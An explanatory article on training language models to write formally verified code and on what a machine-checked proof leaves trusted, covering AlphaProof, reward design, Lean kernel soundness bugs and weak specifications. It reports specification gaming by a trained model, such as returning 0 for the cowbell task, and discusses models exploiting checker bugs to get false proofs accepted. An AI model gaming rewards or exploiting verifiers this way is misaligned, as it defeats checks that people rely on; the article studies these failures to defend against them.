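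Many of those translations must have been wrong. In a test, the final version of the translator translated 60% of 50 olympiad problems correctly on its first attempt. But AlphaProof could still practise on a mistranslated problem, because it could try to disprove statements as well as prove them, and Lean checks a disproof just as strictly. For example, x² ≥ x is true for every whole number x. If the translation has "every real number" instead, the statement is false, because x = ½ is a counterexample. By disproving it, the system would learn something valid about mathematics, even though it would not have solved the original problem.

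AlphaZero started from nothing, but AlphaProof's network trained on existing material before any reinforcement learning. It learned first from about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, and then from about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean's mathematical library. Reinforcement learning of this kind takes little human labour but a lot of computation. The main phase of trial and error took roughly 80,000 processor-days, and producing the translations took another 100,000.

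For each of the hardest problems, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, and a copy of AlphaProof trained on them and the original problem. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of 258 past International Mathematical Olympiad problems when it searched for 12 processor-hours per problem, and 58.3% with this extra training at 500 processor-days per problem.

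In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof's first major success. It had solved three of the five non-geometry problems at that year's olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved, after two to three days of extra training on each. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The result is now mainly of historical interest because Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had reached gold-medal level by 2025, as Tan notes in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a master's thesis at MIT.

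### The mathematics of a 0/1 reward

Training a language model on proofs of programs usually involves a simpler algorithm than AlphaProof's, with no search. Suppose a model writes attempt y at a given task with probability π(y). The reward r(y) is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is then

```
p = Σ π(y) · r(y)
```

which is just the probability that an attempt passes. Training should change the model's weights in whichever direction increases p. The checker is an ordinary program, and it has no slope to follow, but the model's probabilities do. Since the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y),

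```
gradient of p = Σ π(y) · r(y) · gradient of log π(y)
              = average of  r(y) · gradient of log π(y)  over the model's own attempts
```

We can estimate an average over the model's own attempts by sampling. The algorithm draws some attempts, runs the checker on each, and changes the weights to make the accepted ones more probable.

With rewards of 0 and 1, failures have no effect on this estimate. The estimate is also noisy because it does not account for how hard the task is. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from every reward. A fixed baseline does not change the estimate's average, because the probabilities of all possible attempts always add up to 1, so the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero. It makes the estimate less noisy and gives failures a negative weight.

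AlphaZero had a network that estimated the result from each position, which could serve as a baseline of this kind. For programs and proofs, it is hard to predict from the first half of an attempt whether the whole will verify. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method that Tan uses, avoids the prediction by having the model attempt the same task several times and comparing the attempts with each other. The advantage of attempt i, which is the weight it gets in the update, is

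```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)
```

If the model makes eight attempts and two of them verify, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If only one attempt had verified, its advantage would have been about +2.65, because a rare success is more informative than a common one.

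The same number applies to every token in an attempt. If a program fails because of one wrong loop invariant, the update also discourages the correct lines around it. Training can separate the parts that matter from the rest only gradually, by comparing many attempts. The full algorithm limits how much one update can change the probability of any token, so that a few lucky attempts do not distort the model.

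If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is then 0 as well (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero), and the model learns nothing from the computation it has spent. Eight successes teach it nothing either. Tan gives the probability that a group of K independent attempts contains both successes and failures, if each attempt succeeds with probability p:

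```
1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ
```

In a group of eight attempts, the chance of an informative group is about 90% when each attempt has a 25% chance of success, 8% when that chance is 1%, and 0.8% when it is 0.1%. At 0.1%, the model would need about 1,000 attempts on average to produce one informative group.

One response is to choose tasks that the model sometimes solves. In AlphaProof, a scheduling program that Hubert and colleagues call the matchmaker prioritized new statements and those the system had solved in some recent attempts but not others. Statements that the system always solved, or repeatedly failed to solve, came up less often. A statement with recent failures also received a larger search budget each time, up to a limit. Another response is to give the model some credit for failed attempts.

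### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

When an automated verifier rejects an attempt, it also gives details of the failure. Dafny, for example, lists the conditions it could not prove and where they arose. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, turn these reports into a graded score. Their system sorts the conditions into categories, such as postconditions, preconditions and loop invariants, and calculates the fraction proved in each. The score is a weighted average of these fractions. When the model has to write both the program and the proof, postconditions have a weight of 1 and preconditions a weight of ½.

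In a task with four postconditions and two preconditions to prove, an attempt that fails only one postcondition scores (¾ × 1 + 1 × ½) / 1½ ≈ 0.83, and one that fails only three postconditions scores (¼ × 1 + 1 × ½) / 1½ = 0.5. If a group of eight attempts has four of each kind, the mean is 0.67, the standard deviation is 0.17, and the advantages are +1 for the better attempts and −1 for the worse ones. With a 0/1 reward, all eight would score 0, so their advantages would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

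Graded scores give a model more ways to earn reward without doing the work. For example, it could write the loop invariant "true" and collect credit for proving it. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues fix the list of required conditions before the model starts, so any it adds earn nothing. A separate audit checks that the specification is unchanged and that the model has not assumed what it was supposed to prove. A complete proof that passes the audit scores between 2 and 3 points, and a partial proof that passes scores between 0 and 1. An attempt that verifies only after the model changes the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes its conclusion scores −2 at most, which is worse than submitting nothing.

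The researchers compared this reward with two alternatives on tasks from DafnyBench, using a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the share of held-out tasks that each version solved when it was given a correct program and had to write only the proof annotations, and when it had to write both the program and the annotations.

| Training | Proof only | Program and proof |
|---|---|---|
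| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| 0/1 reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Partial credit made little difference when the model wrote only the proof, but a large one when it wrote both parts. Although the untrained model already solved two-thirds of the tasks, groups with no success may still have been common, because that average can include many tasks on which the model almost always fails. Partial credit helps on those tasks. Imitation did worse than no training. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the reference solutions, which show what a finished proof looks like but not how to repair a failing one.

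These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best version of each trained model by its score on the same held-out tasks. They did this for all three methods, so it affects the comparison less than the absolute numbers. On the program-and-proof tasks, a second model, trained only to write proofs, also tried to complete each submission. Without this help, the version trained with partial credit still solved 88.7%. It also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on tasks in Verus, which neither model had seen in training.

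When the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, partial credit in a group where nothing verifies can reinforce an attempt as strongly as full credit would. Suppose that a program earns 0.1 for compiling even if it doesn't verify, and that one attempt out of eight compiles while the rest earn nothing. Its advantage is about +2.65, the same as that of a single valid proof among seven failures, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a reward of 0.1 and a reward of 1.

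### Training on weak specifications

Tan's experiments used a reward of this kind. A program earned 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, made eight attempts at each task. The tasks were programming exercises from the vericoding benchmark, 618 for training and 265 for validation, each with an English description and a formal specification in Dafny. An automatic check gave a score of 0 to any attempt that altered the specification or switched off verification.

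Judged by reward alone, the training was a great success. The model's average reward on the validation tasks rose quickly, from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 updates. Between 53% and 58% of the attempts verified, since a program that only compiled could earn at most 0.1. The run used about 200,000 calls to the verifier.

Tan then read the programs that the model had written for five of the validation tasks. One was an exercise called Cowbell Packing, whose formal specification required only that the result be non-negative. In plainer notation, the model's solution was:

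```
Cowbell(n, k, L) returns result
  precondition    the input is valid
  postcondition   result ≥ 0

  result := 0
```

This program meets its specification for every valid input and is useless for packing cowbells. Another exercise asked for the area of a farm that remained after some land had been taken up by roads. Its specification included a helper function that already computed the answer:

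```
area(a, b) = a·b − a − b + 1          (supplied with the task)

Farm(a, b) returns result
  postcondition   result = area(a, b)

  result := area(a, b)
```

Both programs earned full reward, and the check for cheating did not flag them because the model had not changed either specification. Tan calls this behaviour specification hacking. The more general term is specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated requirement in full without doing what its author wanted.

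The cowbell case is worse than the farm case. The farm program returns the right area, so it would satisfy a customer who wanted it. It is only poor training material, because the model can earn the reward by copying a name from the task instead of working out an algorithm. The cowbell program is wrong and ignores the prompt's English description of the intended result, and the reward encourages the model to ignore such descriptions on other tasks.

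Five tasks are too few to estimate how common such solutions were, but the solutions fit with other evidence from the run. The verified programs were typically very short, and the model's answers to the same tasks changed less and less during training. The model had apparently settled on a few templates. Tan also found that it had drifted towards programs that compiled but did not verify, as expected from the reward of 0.1.

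The comparison with games and AlphaProof is weakest when a software specification is mistranslated. In Go, winning is the whole aim, so a program that wins in an ugly or unexpected way has still done what its designers wanted. AlphaProof was trained to get good at proving things, and almost any statement is practice for that, even a mistranslated one. In verified software, the model writes the program as well as the proof. If the specification is too weak, the easiest program to verify may be the wrong one, and training makes the model more likely to write it.

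This difference disappears if the program is fixed in advance. In the proof-only tasks of Ma and colleagues, for example, the model receives a finished program and only has to supply the missing invariants. A weak specification then just makes the theorem easy to prove. That may waste time, but it can't reward the model for writing a wrong program, because the model doesn't write the program.

An impossible specification is easier to catch than one that is too weak, because a model can prove that no program meets it, as agents could in the Vero benchmark. When a specification is too weak, the cowbell program and a good program both meet it, so the checker accepts both and its result doesn't reveal the problem.

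Fidelity matters in mathematics too once somebody relies on a particular theorem. At the 2024 olympiad, human experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. One was so awkward to express that their first attempts failed, and they did not finish it within a day. Hubert and colleagues could tolerate millions of wrong statements in training, but a proof of the wrong statement would have been worth nothing in the competition.

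### Setting the difficulty without an opponent

AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, and the result of a game stayed uncertain as it improved. A programming task doesn't become harder as the model improves, so someone has to find tasks at the right level. Tan's next experiments show how hard this is when few tasks are available.

To remove tasks with weak specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the benchmark's Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 (29%) from the source used in the first experiment. This is another sign that weak specifications were common in that source, although the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, and the model may have rated some tasks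 wrongly.

Training on the filtered tasks went much worse. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 120 updates, then fell to 0.097 by the end. Filtering had made the reward more meaningful but also rarer, and with a model this small, many groups presumably contained no successes. Much of the earlier learning had taken place on the easy, exploitable tasks.

A third experiment used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and let it try each task up to four times, showing it the verifier's error messages between tries. A program that verified on the first try earned 1 point, and each further try reduced the reward by a quarter, to 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42. The penalty for altering the specification was now half a point. Before training, the model solved 5.4% of the held-out tasks within four tries. The best version during training solved 32.5%, and the final version 31.1%.

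The thesis's abstract reports this as an improvement "from 9.7% to 31.1%", but the two numbers come from different models. The first is the smaller model's final average reward with a single try, and the second is the larger model's success rate with up to four tries. Tan acknowledges that the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the error messages. The fairer comparison is with the larger model's own starting point of 5.4%, which still shows a real and quite large gain.

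The error messages don't seem to have helped the model much within a task. In a sample of 320 validation runs, the model succeeded on the first try in 87. Of the 233 runs that began with a failure, only three ended in a valid proof. In more than half of the training runs that began with a failure, the model later replaced its program with something empty or nearly empty. Training on the loop made the model better at writing programs that verify immediately, but not reliably better at repairing programs that fail.

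At least one repair succeeded, for a program that finds the largest element of a list. The model's first invariant was too weak to establish the postcondition. On its fourth try, the model used an invariant much like the one in Dafny's own maximum program, and Dafny accepted the proof.

Tan suggests starting with tasks the model has some chance of solving and moving to harder ones as it improves. AlphaProof's matchmaker did this, but it had 80 million statements to choose from, while Tan had 919 training tasks. AlphaProof could also generate variants of a hard problem without anyone having to check that they meant something useful. A variant of a software task needs a specification that makes sense, at least if the model is going to write a program for it.

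### Where new tasks come from

One possible source is software that people have already verified in another language. *AlphaVerus* (2024), by Pranjal Aggarwal, Bryan Parno and Sean Welleck, translates Dafny programs into Verus, which has far fewer examples to learn from. In the first stage, exploration, a language model writes many candidate translations of each program. If none verifies, a refinement stage repairs the most promising ones. It arranges the repairs as a tree, in which each branch revises the program above it, and puts more effort into programs that seem closer to verification. It measures closeness by combining the share of functions that already verify with the number of errors and warnings that a revision has resolved.

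The successful translations and repairs then become examples in the model's prompt when it attempts the next programs. As the collection grows, the system can translate harder programs, which are added to the collection. This is a form of self-improvement, but the model's weights don't change. The gains come from better examples and could in principle carry over to a different model.

*AlphaVerus* faces the same danger as Tan's training runs. A translation that drops a difficult postcondition is easier to verify than a faithful one, and if it enters the collection, later translations may repeat the omission. The third stage, critique, is meant to filter out translations whose specifications no longer match the original.

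Ma and colleagues also trained their model on SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks based on issues that developers reported in widely used Python projects. Each task includes a formal specification of the behaviour a fix should produce. The model has to write a small Python program with that behaviour and prove it correct with Nagini, an automated verifier for Python. Training raised its success rate on held-out tasks from 56.3% to 100%.

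A perfect score here does not mean that the model fixed all the issues, because the proof covers a small program that represents the relevant behaviour, not the code in the project's repository. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment in which the model had to submit both a proof and a patch for the repository. They graded the patch with the project's own tests, which the model could not see. Training raised the share of patches that passed from 59.6% to 72.5%. At its best, the model completed the proof in 88.1% of attempts, so it must sometimes have proved the right behaviour in the small program but failed to produce it in the repository.

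The reward in this experiment included the test results, so the experiment cannot show how much the proofs contributed to the better patches. A version without the proof-writing assistant improved less, from 62.4% to 68.8%, and its upward trend during training was indistinguishable from chance. The researchers use the tests as their main measure of success because only the tests check the patch itself.

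All of these sources still require judgement about what a specification should contain. The checker can score any number of attempts at a task without help, but someone must first decide whether the specification describes the right program. At the scale that training requires, language models increasingly make that decision. Tan relied on Claude's ratings to choose the tasks, and *AlphaVerus* relies on its critique stage to reject bad translations. A model trained on the remaining tasks can still exploit any weak specification that the filter missed.

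## What must be trusted besides the proof

A machine-checked proof is about a formal description of a program. Its guarantee applies to the program running on a real computer only if everything between the two works as the proof assumes. Researchers call this the trusted base. It includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and the runtime, a library of routines that the compiled program uses for jobs such as allocating memory.

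Ordinary software also depends on most of the trusted base, which can be large. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can compile a working Linux, but nobody has formally verified it. If someone proved a C program correct and compiled it with this compiler, the guarantee would depend on all 100,000 lines.

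The table goes from the proof at the top down to the hardware.

| Part of the trusted base | What goes wrong if it fails | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms and unfinished steps | The theorem depends on something nobody has proved | A list of every axiom the proof uses |
| The statement | The proof establishes a different theorem from the one requested | Automatic comparison with a trusted copy |
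| Proof checker | It accepts a proof of a false statement | A small kernel and several independent checkers |
| Automatic solver | A false condition passes as true | Solvers that produce proofs for a small checker |
| Compiler and runtime | Correct source code turns into a faulty program | Verified compilers, proofs about machine code, random testing |
| Model of the language or processor | The proof describes a machine that behaves differently from the real one | Exact number types, and tests of the model against real machines |
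| Hardware | The chip departs from its own specification, or leaks data in ways the model leaves out | Richer models and hardware fixes |

### A correct proof about the wrong numbers

Binary search shows how a valid proof can certify a faulty program. The algorithm looks for a value in a sorted list by examining the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. If the remaining part of the list runs from position low to position high, the obvious way to find the middle is

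```
mid := (low + high) / 2        (rounded down)
```

In the program, mid must lie between low and high. If 0 ≤ low ≤ high, then 2 · low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 · high, and halving gives low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high. Rounding down cannot take the result below low, because low is a whole number. This completes the proof, which any sound checker will accept.

But the proof is about mathematical integers, which have no maximum size. A signed 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If low and high are both 1.5 billion, their sum is 3 billion, which doesn't fit. On typical hardware it wraps around to 3,000,000,000 − 2³² = −1,294,967,296, so mid becomes −647,483,648. The program then tries to read a position before the start of the list.

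The checker is right here, because the theorem is true of the numbers it is about. A Dafny program with plain integers would even run correctly, because Dafny compiles them to numbers of unlimited size. The problem arises if someone rewrites the program with 32-bit numbers for speed and still relies on the old proof.

Stating the theorem for 32-bit integers exposes the bug. The verifier must then also show that low + high is at most 2,147,483,647, and it can't, because the precondition allows larger sums. The usual repair is

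```
mid := low + (high − low) / 2
```

Here high − low is between 0 and high, and adding half of it to low gives at most high, so every intermediate result fits if high does. The SymCrypt theorem about remainders ruled out the same kind of overflow by including a proof that the product fits in 64 bits.

### Checking the axioms and the statement

A gap marked `sorry` may be in a lemma that the theorem uses only indirectly. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly, with a special entry if any part of the proof is unfinished. Three standard axioms are normal in Lean mathematics, and anything else on the list needs an explanation.

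*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) measured the effect of this audit on 100 proof tasks from existing software projects. With Lwin's framework, GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort solved all 100 tasks by the benchmark's own rules, but only 88 of the proofs passed a strict audit that allowed just the three standard axioms. The best result under the strict audit was 96, with Claude Opus 5. The models were not necessarily at fault, because lemmas already in the projects can contain gaps, and every proof that uses such a lemma inherits them.

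The audit can also reveal an axiom that comes from native evaluation. Normally, if a proof depends on the result of a calculation, the kernel does the calculation step by step. This is slow, so Lean can also run the calculation as compiled code and accept the answer as an axiom. The compiler must then be trusted for the theorem as well as for the finished program.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a proof relies on compiled code. Trail of Bits, a security company, was testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer when it found that one of Lean's string functions behaved differently when compiled. In an extreme case, the function's logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled version gave the whole original string. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, so the company was able to write a few lines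 that Lean accepted as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and the axiom audit listed the extra axiom the proof relied on. Lean's developers merged a fix for the associated memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the disagreement between the two versions within five days.

Auditing the axioms does not establish that the theorem is the right one. In Lean's mathematical library, `IsGreatest` means that an element belongs to a set and that nothing in the set exceeds it, like the two postconditions of the maximum function. Lwin points out that a submission could redefine the name to mean only that the element belongs to the set. Any element of the set would then satisfy the theorem. As with redefining the value of a list of bits, comparing the text alone would miss the change because the theorem would look the same. Lwin's framework therefore also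 rejects new definitions that change what the names in the theorem refer to. A digital fingerprint of the submission then ties all the checks to one version, so nobody can have one file approved and deliver another.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted statement of the task and keeps the submission's own code away from the checker. The separation matters because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads the file. If such a program runs in the same process as the kernel, it can get a bad proof accepted in several ways, even when the kernel has no bugs.

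### Errors in the checker itself

A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. If it accepts a proof of even one contradiction, someone can use that contradiction to prove anything, including that a faulty program meets its specification.

Researchers have shown that Lean's logic is consistent if ordinary set theory, with some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, is consistent. But the kernel, the program that implements this logic, can have bugs like any other program. Voss (2025) wrote on a Lean forum that, as far as Voss knew, nobody had formally verified the kernel.

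Lean 3 had no reported soundness bugs in any release. Lean 4's kernel added features such as fast arithmetic on large numbers and more flexible data types, which introduced some bugs. Rocq has occasionally had soundness bugs because its kernel has many interacting features. Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post by Isabelle's creator, Lawrence Paulson.

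#### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The best-known case of 2026 involved the Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old. Take a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Then repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, working with AI assistance, published a Lean file that appeared to disprove it. The file contained no unfinished steps, and both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different language, accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of what followed. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and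 released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

The kernel had failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. Ordinary source files could not trigger the bug, because the program that reads them makes the same check before anything reaches the kernel. But Comparator did not protect against it, according to Lean's release note.

Nanoda made the check that was missing from the official kernel, but it accepted the file because it left out a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only the older version accepted the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested instead that models had just become strong enough to find bugs of this kind.

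#### More bugs, and what they have in common

Three days before Kumar published the file, Lean had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's August release notes list five soundness bugs, including these two. Two of the five could get past Comparator. In September, Lean fixed three more, which OpenAI's internal models had found and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported.

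The September bugs show that the trusted base includes more than the kernel. One of them was in Lean's runtime, which keeps a 32-bit count of how many places refer to each object in memory. Someone who made this count wrap around, like the sum in the midpoint example, could corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a false proof. The same release also requires a newer version of GMP, Lean's library for large numbers, because earlier versions have bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases.

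All three September bugs need deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician who writes a proof in good faith is very unlikely to run into one. Verified code generation is more exposed because it is meant to let people accept proofs without trusting whoever produced them.

The Collatz file was also unusually easy to suspect, because people look for errors in a disproof of a famous conjecture. A false proof that some program never writes outside its memory would look like thousands of valid ones, and its users would have no reason to examine it.

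### What a second checker adds

Several independent checkers can be much more reliable together than one alone, even if none is perfect. If two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will accept only about one faulty proof in a million.

But checkers are often less independent than they appear. The part of lean4lean that handles data types is a port of the official kernel's code, and it has the bug that Kumar exploited. Another checker, sonanoda, started as a copy of nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*. Even separately written checkers can accept the same false proof. Nanoda also accepted the one that exploited one of the September bugs, although lean4lean is believed to be free of that bug. For another September bug, however, nanoda rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had produced.

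The probability argument also depends on faulty proofs arising by accident. If a system keeps trying until both checkers accept, the risk depends on whether a faulty proof that passes both exists and how hard it is to find. At one chance in a million per attempt, the probability of at least one success in a million independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A capable model can do better than random guessing, especially if it can read both checkers' code. The checkers don't need to share a bug, since the Collatz file exploited a separate one in each. Reinforcement learning is also a search of this kind, because a faulty proof that passes would earn the same reward as a valid one.

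A second checker still makes the search harder if both are up to date. The damage from a kernel bug is also easier to repair than the damage from many other software failures, because once the developers have fixed the kernel, anyone can run the new version on stored proofs and see which ones fail.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for checkers, helps find such errors before they matter. In its tests, sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs and accepted 100 of the 102 valid ones. Failing to accept a valid proof is inconvenient but safe. Because this can happen, a rejection by a second checker is a reason to investigate, not conclusive evidence that the theorem is false. In one of Lwin's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, an independent checker accepted 63 of the 69 proofs it judged.

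The arena gives each checker a file with a proof already exported from Lean, as Breitner, Henson and colleagues (2026) discussed when the arena was starting. It does not check whether that file faithfully represents the original theorem.

### Automatic solvers

Using an automated verifier means trusting more software than a kernel. If Dafny leaves out a condition when it translates the code into logic, or if the solver Z3 wrongly reports that a condition holds, Dafny may accept a faulty program. Z3 is also much larger than a typical kernel because it has to search for proofs quickly.

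One remedy is to make the solver produce a proof that a kernel can check. Lean's built-in solver, `grind`, works this way, as de Moura explains. Bugs in the solver then mostly cause failed proofs. Lean's August and September release notes both list fixes for cases where `grind` produced an invalid proof and the kernel rejected it. Without the kernel's check, Lean could have accepted false theorems.

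The translation into conditions can itself be proved correct. Veil is a Lean-based tool for verifying protocols between computers, and its developers proved that its condition generator follows the meaning of the specification language. De Moura reports that while moving the Rabia protocol to Veil, they noticed a mismatch between two versions of an invariant. The earlier verification had used one tool for part of the work and Rocq for the rest, and neither could detect the mismatch.

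### Compilers, runtimes and the verified zlib

A proof about source code applies to the running program only if the compiler and the runtime preserve what the source code does. A verified compiler such as CompCert greatly reduces the risk from the compiler. A smaller translator can also replace the ordinary compiler. De Moura describes how SampCert, a verified library for adding random noise to private data, has its own program for extracting the deployed code from Lean. Users then have to trust the extractor instead of Lean's compiler.

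Amazon's Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, relies partly on testing. Its developers prove theorems about a model written in Lean, but customers use a separate program written in Rust. Every night, about 100 million random tests compare the two. The tests can miss a rare disagreement, so they give weaker evidence than a proof that the two match. However, they also exercise the real compiler and machine.

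A case from early 2026 shows how a proof and its trusted base can come apart in practice. Ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved theorems about the result, called lean-zip. In a March talk, *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming*, de Moura described the achievement with the words "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." One of the main theorems, in plainer notation, is

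```
decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
    for every compression level and all data under 1 gigabyte
```

Senjak (2018) had already proved a similar result by hand in Rocq, then called Coq, so the work was new mainly because AI agents did it. The theorem is a strong guarantee against losing data, but a pair of functions that never compress anything would also satisfy it.

The programmer kirancodes then tested the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs to see whether it crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation and gave the code to a Claude agent without telling it that the code had been verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with some 105 million executions in total. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it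 found two faults.

One was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes of data, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. This calculation can overflow like the midpoint. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, then 24 + n wraps around to 23. The runtime reserved only 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read far more data into them. The fault affected every Lean program that reserved memory in this way, and proofs about lean-zip could not reveal it because they assumed the runtime was correct. The developers had a fix under review by the time kirancodes updated the post.

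The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives. An archive's central directory lists the compressed size of each file, and the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's actual size. A tiny archive with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The agents had proved nothing about this part of the library.

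The absence of memory errors in lean-zip's own code isn't strong evidence for the value of the proofs, because Lean's design already rules out most such errors. An unverified Lean program would probably have done well too. Fuzzers also mainly look for crashes, so these tests provide less evidence about whether the output was always right, which is what the main theorem guarantees. Better evidence comes from a 2011 study, cited by kirancodes, in which researchers tested the CompCert compiler with random programs and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

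Whether lean-zip was "bug-free" depends on what counts as part of the program. Someone who uses it as a library to compress data in memory gets the theorem's guarantee, as long as the runtime works correctly, but someone who opens archives from strangers can lose a server to a bug in the unverified code. The same ambiguity led to a public dispute in February 2026. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by CE Labs, which replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. A buyer would have to know exactly which functions the proofs cover to judge whether these claims conflict.

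### Processor models and hardware

A proof about the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, but it relies on a formal model of the processor, which describes what each instruction does to the registers and memory. For instance, AlphaProof Code's proofs about Signal depend on a machine description that is part of their 26,000 trusted lines. If the model describes one instruction incorrectly, a property proved with it may not hold on the real processor.

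Models also have to change when the hardware does. De Moura describes a project to build a verified compiler for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, whose instruction set changes several times a week. The hardware engineers and the verification engineers use the same Lean simulator, so everyday work is more likely to expose a mistake in the model. Other models are deliberately narrow. Kraken, a Lean model of the processors in most desktop computers and servers, is meant for sequential programs that use common registers and memory, so it would not support a proof about several programs running at once.

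Even an accurate description of the instructions can leave out something that matters. In a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware vulnerabilities, because processors didn't work the way the models assumed. To save time, modern processors begin some instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them. They discard the results that turn out to be unneeded, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can detect these traces by timing memory accesses and use them to work out secret data. A model that contains only registers and memory leaves out the cache and timing, so a program can be provably secure in the model and still leak its keys on a real processor.

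Researchers can add some of this to the model, for example by recording which memory addresses a program reads and which branches it takes. A proof can then show that neither depends on a secret, which rules out many timing attacks. But the proof covers only the kinds of leak that the model includes.

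## How a correct proof can certify the wrong program

A program can have a valid proof, a sound checker, a correct compiler and an accurate model of the processor behind it and still be wrong, because the proof only shows that it meets its specification. For a function f with precondition P and postcondition Q, the specification amounts to this:

```
for every input x:   if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))
```

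Let S be the set of all programs that satisfy this statement, and A the set of programs that the customer would accept. A proof shows that a program is in S, but the customer needs to know that it is in A. If the customer has no other reason to trust the author, they can conclude this only if every program in S is also in A. Otherwise, as when the specification is incomplete, the author could have delivered an unwanted program from S with an equally valid proof.

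A specification can also be too strict, so that S leaves out programs the customer would accept. This wastes effort, and if S is empty nobody can finish the task, but it doesn't by itself lead anyone to accept a bad program.

Strengthening the postcondition makes S smaller. Strengthening the precondition makes it larger, because the program then has to be right for fewer inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) has an example in which a language model got both parts wrong. The function in question should swap the case of a letter and return any other character unchanged. In plainer notation, the model's specification was:

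```
precondition    c is between 'A' and 'z'
postcondition   if c is a lower-case letter, the result is an upper-case letter
```

OpenJML, a verifier for Java, accepted the function with this specification, but it could also have accepted one that always returned M. The precondition excludes characters such as + and ~, so callers cannot rely on the function's answer for those characters, even though it handles them properly.

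### Specifying a sort

Sorting shows how much a specification has to include even for a simple task. Most people would start by requiring the output, R, to be in ascending order:

```
R[i] ≤ R[i+1]   for every i with 0 ≤ i < length(R) − 1
```

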